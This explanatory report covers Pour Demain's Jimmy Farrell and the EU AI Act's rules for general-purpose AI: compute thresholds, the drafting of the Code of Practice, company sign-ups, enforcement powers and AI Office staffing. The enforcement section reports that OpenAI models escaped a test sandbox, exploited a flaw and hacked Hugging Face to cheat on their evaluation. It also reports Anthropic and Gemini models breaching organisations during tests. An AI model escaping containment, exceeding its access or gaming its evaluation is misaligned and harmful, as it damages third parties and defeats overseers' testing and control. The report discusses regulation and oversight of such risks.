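# Jimmy Farrell on the EU's Rules and Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

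## Jimmy Farrell, Pour Demain and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Jimmy Farrell is a policy specialist at Pour Demain, a think tank that works on technology policy in Switzerland, the European Union and international bodies. He focuses on the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build them into many products. The AI Act became law in 2024, and the European Commission, which proposed it, calls it the world's first comprehensive law for AI. Its duties for GPAI models fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

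### Farrell and his employer

Farrell has a bachelor's degree in economics and a master's in public policy, both from Erasmus University Rotterdam. He has worked in public affairs consultancy in the EU, close to industry, on digital and fintech policy. Before joining Pour Demain, he worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of the European Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), one of the two committees that led on the law. This suggests that he knows how the text came about. Secretariat staff serve the committee's members whatever their party, so the job is not evidence of what he thought of the text.

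All of this comes from two short biographies, OECD's *Jimmy Farrell* and Tech Policy Press' *Jimmy Farrell*, which match almost word for word and so amount to one source. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, calls him Pour Demain's "EU AI Policy Lead", while Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, calls him "Co-Lead". Neither biography gives dates for his jobs, so the year he joined Pour Demain and his exact title today are unclear. The OECD also lists him as a civil society member of its Expert Group on AI Incidents.

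OECD's *David Marti*, a profile of a colleague of Farrell's, describes Pour Demain as a Swiss think tank, while Weblaw's *David Marti* describes it as a European one. Pour Demain's 2023 publications under Marti's name are a report on AI in Switzerland's critical infrastructure and an article whose title calls for a clearer view of AI in the country. Farrell did not co-write either. For *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland*, Pour Demain staff interviewed experts from 38 Swiss organisations in energy and healthcare about their use of AI. The experts did not know who would be liable for an automated decision, and they lacked the evaluation schemes and certificates that are standard in their industries for other technologies.

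The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes $70,000 for the general support of Pour Demain, out of about $19 million recommended in that round. The funder was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. None of the fund's three panels of recommenders allocated any money to Pour Demain. The whole $70,000 came from a simulated extra recommender, which the fund had built by averaging the preferences of the real ones. The fund lists no grant to Pour Demain in its 2025 or 2026 rounds. No funding statement by Pour Demain itself was found, so the grant's share of its budget is unknown.

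### Two tiers of duties

*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) divides the rules for GPAI models into a baseline for every provider (Article 53 of the Act) and a second tier of safety and security requirements for models with "systemic risk" (Article 55).

Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models. It must also give companies that build on the model documentation that explains its abilities and limits well enough for them to meet their own duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model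 carries systemic risk.

Systemic risk, in the Act, is a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced GPAI models. The harm may be to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be of a kind that can spread through the products that rest on the model. Providers of such models owe everything in Article 53 and four things more under Article 55:

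- They must evaluate the model, which includes adversarial testing, that is, deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- They must assess systemic risks at EU level and reduce them.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model, and the hardware it sits on, against theft and intrusion.

The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how providers can show they meet these duties. According to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the duties apply to new models from August 2025 and to models already on the market from August 2027.

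A model's tier depends first on how much computation went into training it, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations by a computer. The lower threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. Article 53 then applies. The upper threshold, a hundred times higher, is in the Act itself. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and Article 55 applies.

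A common rule of thumb shows where a given model falls. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text), so that

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. But it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. The result is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the upper threshold. On compute alone, the providers of both models have the Article 53 duties, but only Meta also has the second set of duties.

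### How the upper tier came about

None of this was in the Commission's original proposal of April 2021. That text regulated AI systems by their intended use, so it classed software that screens job applicants as high-risk but not spam filters. Models with no particular purpose had no obvious place in this scheme. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, lawmakers added a separate set of rules for them after ChatGPT and similar models appeared while the law was still under negotiation.

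The first attempts to cover general-purpose AI relied on the Act's high-risk category. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) traces them through the Council, where the national governments sit. One draft put certain duties on general-purpose AI that might become part of a high-risk system, and the Czech presidency then proposed that such AI should meet all the high-risk duties. In June 2023, Parliament instead added "foundation model", roughly what the final Act calls a GPAI model, to the text for the first time and gave providers duties whatever the risk category of the eventual use.

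Parliament, Council and Commission negotiated over these positions in the trilogues, the closed talks in which they agree on the final text of a law. Spain, which held the Council presidency, sought a compromise. Its plan for the session of 24 October 2023, summarised in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), had three tiers. All foundation models would have to meet some transparency requirements. "Very capable" models would have to meet additional requirements, and training compute would be a criterion for identifying them. The law firm CMS describes the third tier as covering general-purpose systems built on foundation models and used at scale.

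France and Germany objected, and in November Italy joined them. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, the three governments asked in a joint paper for codes of conduct without an initial sanction regime. They argued that the risk lies in what people do with an AI system rather than "in the technology itself", so the law should govern systems and uses. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that they wanted the code to follow the principles the G7 countries had just agreed in the Hiroshima process.

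Industry associations backed the objection with their own reasons. DigitalEurope's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint statement of 23 November, stressed that Europe was already far behind, with 8% of its companies using AI against a Commission target of 75% for 2030, and barely 3% of the world's AI start-ups worth over a billion dollars coming from the EU. The signatories also doubted that anyone could measure which models were "high-impact". Four days later, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) complained of diverging and unclear definitions and asked lawmakers to regulate uses rather than types of technology.

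On the other side, Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023) had already urged Parliament's negotiators in August to keep their promise of rules specifically for foundation models. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had proposed a definition that covered tasks for which nobody had designed the system. Such tasks expose a weakness in the three governments' position. A law about uses works when a business is behind the use, such as the employer who buys the screening software. It is much less effective when somebody asks a model for help with a cyberattack, because that person will ignore the law. Only the model's developer is in a position to test for that danger in advance.

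An open letter supporting the Spanish plan made a more political case. Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (2023) reports that the signatories pointed to the G7 code, the British and American safety institutes and the White House's executive order. They argued that none of these was regulation and that Europe could be the first to set enforceable rules for models used worldwide. The notice names only the institute as a signatory. No paper or open letter by Pour Demain from those months has been found.

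The talks were still deadlocked shortly before the final session, due on 6 December. Agence Europe's *AI Act European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that Parliament's negotiators had not ruled out a code of conduct, which eventually provided the way to an agreement. The deal of 8 December kept binding duties for the most capable models and included a code as a means of showing compliance with the law. France, Germany and Italy got their code, but not the period without sanctions that they had wanted. The deal also reduced the number of tiers from three to two. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, describes the change in vocabulary as a shift from "high" to "systemic" risk, and notes how uncertain the benchmarks for systemic risk were.

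### Training compute as a measure of risk

In no known text does Farrell or Pour Demain argue for the systemic-risk tier itself, so the case for it here comes from the Act and from other people. The premise is that danger grows with general capability, which has tended to grow with training compute. Compute is also a practical measure because it is a single number that a provider can estimate before training begins, which gives everyone time to prepare. Outsiders can check it roughly from the size of the model and of its training data.

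An obvious objection is that the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous it is, and the two models above support this. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, scoring 90.2% against 73.8% on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Yet of the two, the Act presumes systemic risk only in Llama, the weaker model, which took more than ten times as much compute to train.

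This will probably happen again. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. The Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" makes the mismatch worse, because the bar it sets rises as the most advanced models improve. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses after release, and many recent models get much of their capability from reasoning at length before they answer.

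It is less clear which measure would be better. Even *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a critical paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using compute for now, though it calls compute an imperfect proxy. It argues that the amount of training data would be a worse measure, because the quality of data matters more than its volume and providers have to track compute anyway to work out their energy use. The paper asks for an alternative route based on capabilities but concedes that benchmarks cannot yet serve as the only legal test, because models soon reach the top scores, new benchmarks replace old ones, and there is no standard way to run them.

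The Act therefore treats the threshold flexibly. A model above 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it exceptionally does not. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. For this it considers a longer list of criteria, including benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and how many businesses and people in the EU use the model. It can also amend the threshold without reopening the whole law.

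The complaint is therefore a strong objection to using compute as a measure of risk, but a weaker one to using it as a first filter. If a model is wrongly placed above the threshold, the error is fairly easy to correct because the provider has every reason to point it out. Errors below the threshold are harder to correct, since the provider of a capable model trained with relatively little compute gains nothing by volunteering for the Article 55 obligations. Such a model stays in the lower tier until officials notice it, test it and decide to act.

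## The Code of Practice: Farrell's guide, the drafting and the companies' response

Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not list those risks or say how much reduction is enough. The Code of Practice supplies that detail. Farrell's fullest known text on the Code is a guide he co-wrote, "An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI". It dates from July 2024 and appears on the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act. The version of 30 October 2024 lists Afek Shamir, a fellow at Pour Demain, as his co-author, and the latest update, from August 2025, lists Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute.

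### A stopgap for missing standards

In *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, Farrell and Shamir (2024) present the Code as a stopgap until technical standards are ready. European standards bodies normally turn a law's general duties into such standards, and a company that follows them can be confident it is complying with the law. Writing them can take three years, and longer for a subject as technical as GPAI models. The duties for these models were due to apply from August 2025, but in October 2024 the Commission had not yet drafted its request for standards. The Code was meant to fill the gap until August 2027 or later. Farrell and Shamir also expected it to form the basis of the eventual standards, so its wording could still matter long after they replace it.

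They describe the Code as not legally binding, but write that following it gives a "presumption of conformity" with Articles 53 and 55, which slightly overstates the protection. Under the Act, only harmonised European standards give this presumption, which leaves the regulator to show that a company has broken the law. A provider may "rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance, but this is a weaker protection because the AI Office can still find the demonstration inadequate. The Code's copyright chapter also warns signatories (providers formally agreeing to follow the Code or one of its chapters) that following it does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, since the courts decide that.

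Signing still has practical benefits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code. It also promised that, at the start, it would treat signatories that had not immediately put every measure in place as acting in good faith. Signatories can leave at any time.

A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them. Farrell and Shamir thought this would possibly be "more burdensome and time-consuming", and compared it to the position of X, formerly Twitter, after it left the EU's code on disinformation and the Commission insisted on pursuing its compliance by other routes. According to the Commission's FAQ, non-signatories must report their measures to the AI Office and explain why these are sufficient, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them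 with the Code. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

### How the experts wrote it

According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the AI Office at first planned to draft the Code behind closed doors, and opened the process after public and political pressure. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Farrell and Shamir list them with their subjects:

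| Working group | Subject | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert |
| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald |
| 3 | Technical measures against systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio |
| 4 | Providers' internal risk management | Marietje Schaake |

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024. Companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups could all take part, though an organisation could send only one representative to each working group. Nobody was paid, and the chairs could have no financial interest in the outcome. They also had to work through almost 430 submissions from an earlier public consultation.

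The model providers also had a series of workshops alone with the chairs. Farrell and Shamir report that the Commission justified these on the grounds that providers are the "main addressees" of the Code, and promised to share the minutes with all participants. They do not criticise the arrangement, but Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in June 2025, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end. It is hard to tell how much the companies gained from it. Industry had objected to external risk assessments in the third draft, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, but the final text still provides for outside evaluators.

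The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and gave participants two weeks to comment (Oliver, 2024). A second draft followed on 19 December. The third, in March 2025, had 18 commitments and was open for comment until 30 March. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May for the Code, but the final version came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply. It has 12 commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then confirmed that the Code was adequate.

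Pour Demain's role is mostly unknown. The only hint is in the guide, where Farrell and Shamir left an outdated timeline, explaining that they could not share the new one "due to confidentiality concerns", so they had probably seen papers that circulated only among participants. No submissions by Pour Demain on the three drafts have come to light, nor have any op-eds by Farrell about the Code.

Farrell and Shamir speculated in the guide that a permanent task force that included signatories might review and adapt the Code. They were roughly right. The AI Office now chairs a Signatory Taskforce, although the Commission describes the taskforce's job as making sure that signatories apply the Code consistently.

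### From identifying a risk to releasing a model

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must first write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how they will assess risks, who is responsible, and what level of risk they will accept. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers must finalise the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model has crossed the threshold. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework also sets trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute, at which providers run lighter tests during development.

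The full assessment comes before release. Suppose that a company is worried that its new model could help criminals break into computer systems.

1. It identifies the risk. Signatories must always assess four: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. They must also look for others. For each one, the company writes scenarios, such as an amateur using the model to shut down a hospital's network.
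2. It analyses the risk. It gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks and the opinions of experts. It then tests the model itself, perhaps by setting it hacking tasks, or by measuring how much better people do at them with its help. From all this it estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate may be a number, a score or a description in words.
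3. It compares the result with risk tiers that it has defined in its framework, at least one of which the model must not yet have reached. One tier might be the ability to attack a well-defended network without human help. The company has to leave a safety margin, because testers may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may find ways around the safeguards.
4. It decides. If the risk is acceptable, the company may go ahead. If not, it must add protections, restrict the model's use or keep it off the market, and then go through the assessment again.

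Before release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report that documents this work. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, including ones with very few safeguards, unless a comparably safe model is already available. It may not take legal action against people who test the model in good faith. It must report any serious incident that affects critical infrastructure to the authorities within two days.

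The weak point is the third step, because the company writes the tiers itself. The Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe above which a release is unacceptable, so a company with lenient tiers could follow every step and still release a dangerous model. The procedure does make the company commit in writing and give reasons that officials can challenge. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this a minimum standard that is already "far beyond current industry practices" and would improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

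### The dispute over fundamental rights

The worst dispute of the drafting was over the list of risks that signatories must always assess. It began with the first draft, which included large-scale discrimination on its main list. But CDT (2024), a digital rights organisation, complained that the draft neglected proven harms to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood".

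The third draft made matters worse for these critics. The Code had always had a second category of risks alongside the main list. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Human rights are universal, not optional*, an op-ed against the draft, points out that this category had gone from "additional" to "optional". A provider could now comply fully with the Code without examining those risks.

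Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act then wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they were alarmed that assessing and reducing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". Their objection carries some weight because they knew what Parliament thought it had agreed to.

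The chairs' reasons for the change are unclear, but one may be that the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants just as a new one can, so discrimination arguably does not fit, and the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems already cover hiring software. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights, and a biased model that thousands of employers use through different products is a fair example of harm that spreads. Any single risk is open to argument under the definition, but it is hard to see how the definition could make the whole category optional.

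The final text is a compromise. When signatories list possible risks, they must now consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and decide which of the listed risks are systemic. Only the four risks named in the Code automatically go through the full assessment. Others do so only if the provider concludes that they are systemic, which it has little incentive to do. Still, the two co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, welcomed the Code as timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025).

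Farrell's position on this dispute is not known. The closest statement is in the guide, which said months before the third draft that the Code is intended to reflect the Act faithfully, "including with regard to health, safety and fundamental rights concerns". That describes the Code's purpose and is hard to read as a judgment on the later text.

### Who signed and who refused

Industry's first reaction to the final Code was guarded. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that Marco Leto Barone of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, said companies would have to decide whether it was workable.

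Meta quickly decided not to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025, writing that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. He also cited the European companies that had called for a delay to the rules. Meta must still comply with the Act, and it may well end up comparing its own practices with the Code, measure by measure.

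Google signed the Code, but without enthusiasm. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it acknowledged that the final version was better for innovation than the earlier ones, and said Europe could gain €1.4 trillion a year from AI by 2034. It also warned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing" the development and use of AI in Europe. It was particularly worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

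xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. As the safety chapter is by far the most demanding of the three, xAI's choice sits awkwardly with the idea that companies stayed away mainly because of the safety work.

As of September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which has signed only part of it. The 21 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are small firms for which the safety chapter is irrelevant, so the total is less informative than the names. Meta still has not signed, nor have the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu. A separate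 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content has far more signatories but covers different duties, as the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* explains.

No comment by Farrell or Pour Demain on the companies' objections has come to light.

### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Kaplan did not name the measures he had in mind, but critics can point to good examples. The Code includes free access for outside evaluators and published summaries of safety reports, neither of which Article 55 mentions. Article 53 requires a copyright policy, and the Code adds that signatories must keep their web crawlers away from sites that authorities have identified as persistent infringers and must take technical steps to stop models from producing infringing content. In *EU AI Act unpacked #19*, the law firm Freshfields had already found "new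 obligations not included in the AI Act" in the Code's first draft.

A company can avoid only some of this by not signing. If the AI Office judges every company against the Code, 13 appointed experts have in effect written rules for the whole industry without a vote in Parliament or the Council. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* said that companies that sign go on the "good guys list", while those that refuse make themselves targets.

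The official reply, quoted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* by the law firm Paul, Weiss, is that the Code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". The Act offers decent support for this. Article 56 says that codes should cover the measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks, so lawmakers intended somebody else to fill in the detail. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so the law can demand a practice that is well ahead of what companies usually do. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, even mentions independent external testing, though only "as appropriate".

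The critics' case against the core of the safety chapter is weak, because it is hard to assess and reduce a risk without identifying it, testing for it and deciding how much of it to accept. Their case is stronger against the additional measures, above all free access for outsiders and the copyright measures, which have little basis in the Act's wording. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it meets Article 55 without these measures. The Commission would have to base its reply on the Act, because the Code does not bind non-signatories.

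## Enforcing the rules: the AI Office's staff and the push to delay the Act

The GPAI duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Act gave companies a year before anyone could enforce them. Until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not force a provider to answer it. The AI Office alone enforces these rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), so a company such as OpenAI deals with one regulator in Brussels instead of 27 national ones.

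### Questions, tests and recalls

In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes three powers, each more severe than the last. For example, a company might state in its Model Report that its new model cannot break into a well-defended network, and the AI Office might doubt that claim.

Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand the company's test records and set a deadline. If these do not settle the matter, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must then provide access to the model, and to its source code if the AI Office asks for that. An alert from the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also lead to an evaluation. If the tests give serious grounds for concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require better safeguards. In an extreme case it can restrict the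 model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. (A recall would achieve little against a model like Llama, which anyone can download and keep.)

Most disputes will probably end earlier. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and if the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle this way. Settling is quicker than litigation, but it only works if the commitments are specific enough to check.

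Article 101 adds fines:

maximum fine = 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, the 3% limit applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is €3 million, so the ceiling is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The Commission must set the actual fine according to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and take into account any commitments the company made under the Code.

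Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model. This appears to be a mistake. Article 101 lists both offences under the same 3% ceiling as the rest. The 1% figure is in Article 99, which covers companies that mislead national authorities. A lower fine for withholding information would give a company with something to hide a good reason not to disclose it.

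### The first four months

The AI Office gained its new powers amid a scandal over AI models hacking organisations. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment, used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did this to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

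The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. More than 30 providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post by TIC's en la Web. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others, about copyright and transparency, went mainly to providers that had skipped the AI Office's voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training content.

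The Commission took a harder tone in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

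In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting, says that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's hacks because it had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round.

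Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The New York Times therefore called the Hugging Face case a murky area for enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as planned trials outside the laboratory, and an escape hardly fits that description.

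The AI Office has stronger arguments. Stan calls one of the two OpenAI models, Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe when the test took place, the exemption for unreleased models would do little to help OpenAI. Both companies have also signed the Code, which commits them to assess the risk of losing control of a model and to keep their models secure. Whatever the legal status of the test, the AI Office can ask whether they do this well enough for the models Europeans already use. Virkkunen's list of subjects suggests that the office is doing so.

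No fine, compulsory evaluation or recall was publicly known by early December 2026. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Four months is a short time, though. Christoph notes that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Those proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously.

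### Pour Demain's figure of 160

The Commission's platform team had years of experience with competition cases and more staff than the AI Office. Pour Demain's best-known contribution to the enforcement debate is a report on the AI Office's resources. In May 2026 Christoph described the report as recent and said it found that the office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate for the work ahead. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030. The report itself has not been found, so its authors, its exact date, how it arrived at 160 and any part Farrell had in it are unknown.

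Others have since repeated the number. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item, reports on an open letter in which eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030. It is not known whether Pour Demain was one of the eight.

The AI Office's total headcount is the wrong number to compare with 160. The office also promotes the use of AI in Europe and supports national authorities, so its headcount is a poor measure of how many people supervise GPAI models. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reports the figures Virkkunen gave a Polish member of Parliament for both the whole office and its safety unit. Earlier counts appear in Voss's *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025).

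| Group | Staff | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole AI Office | about 85 | December 2024 | Voss |
| Whole AI Office | more than 125 | autumn 2025 | Transformer |
| Whole AI Office | more than 140 | 2026, before August | Pisonero Hernández |
| Staff implementing the AI Act | about 30 | December 2024 | Voss |
| AI safety unit | more than 40 | 2026, before August | Pisonero Hernández |
| Unit that evaluates models | 36 | July 2026 | Stan |
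| UK AI Security Institute | about 250, of whom about 90 technical | August 2025 | Transformer |

Going from 40 people to 160 by 2030 would mean adding about 30 a year. The whole office has grown by roughly 35 a year since the end of 2024, so at that pace nearly every additional person would have to work on GPAI models. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because some staff outside the safety unit also check whether providers comply. Fortune reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but not how many of them would work on GPAI models.

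In December 2024, Voss had asked for more staff, and sooner, with over 200 people implementing the rules within a year. Transformer reports that he wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. Those units are closer to the group Pour Demain counts than the whole office is.

The British institute studies advanced models and has no law to enforce, so its size is no guide to how many people a regulator needs. But its hiring shows that a European government can recruit about 90 technical staff for this work within two years. The institute also started with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations that Transformer cites.

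The best argument for a larger team is that, under the Code, companies write their own risk tiers and do most of their own testing, so the AI Office needs people who can read a Model Report and notice what the company failed to test. AI Founders expects a team of 36 to act mainly on complaints, which would leave many providers unexamined. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the experts who led the drafting of the Code also doubted that the EU had the resources to enforce its rules. It finds the shortage of expertise especially severe for AI agents, the kind of system involved in the summer's hacks.

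The Commission replies that headcount alone understates the existing team's strength. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency also supports it. The AI Office can also call on its scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Agence Europe. The Commission's argument is reasonable for evaluations, where a few outside specialists can achieve a lot, although Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models. It is less convincing for routine supervision, because somebody inside the office still has to read the answers from more than 30 providers.

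So there is a good case for having well over 40 people. It is much harder to judge whether the right number is 100, 160 or 200 without knowing how Pour Demain did its calculations.

### Why the posts are hard to fill

More posts will not help much if they stay empty. In autumn 2025, Transformer found that the safety unit still had no head and that the office had not appointed a lead scientific adviser, although applications had closed the previous December. According to Mätzler, the office had filled the adviser's post by the time enforcement began.

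Pay is the obvious problem. Recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000, taxed at low rates, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Michael McNamara, the Irish member of Parliament, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. The Commission's rigid pay scales make it hard to offer more, whereas the British institute can pay above normal civil service rates.

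The procedure also takes months, and Uuk said that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, which excludes many of the people who already do this work in London or San Francisco. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said there is also a political wish to balance nationalities, though he doubted that any formal rule requires it. Many Europeans with the right skills have moved to the United States or prefer to live in cities such as Paris or London. At least two AI Office staff members left for the British institute in 2025.

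The citizenship rule and the pay scales apply to the whole Commission, so the AI Office cannot change them for itself. Getting 160 specialists by 2030 would probably require exceptions to the hiring rules as well as more money.

### The push for delay

While critics of the AI Office wanted stronger enforcement, many companies wanted the rules to start later. In the summer of 2025, around fifty European companies asked the Commission in an open letter to pause the Act's implementation for two years, according to ActuIA. The Commission refused, but in November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act that gave companies much of what they wanted on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

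The practical case for delay was strong for those systems because the technical standards companies needed were late. The Commission therefore proposed tying the new starting date to when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for many systems.

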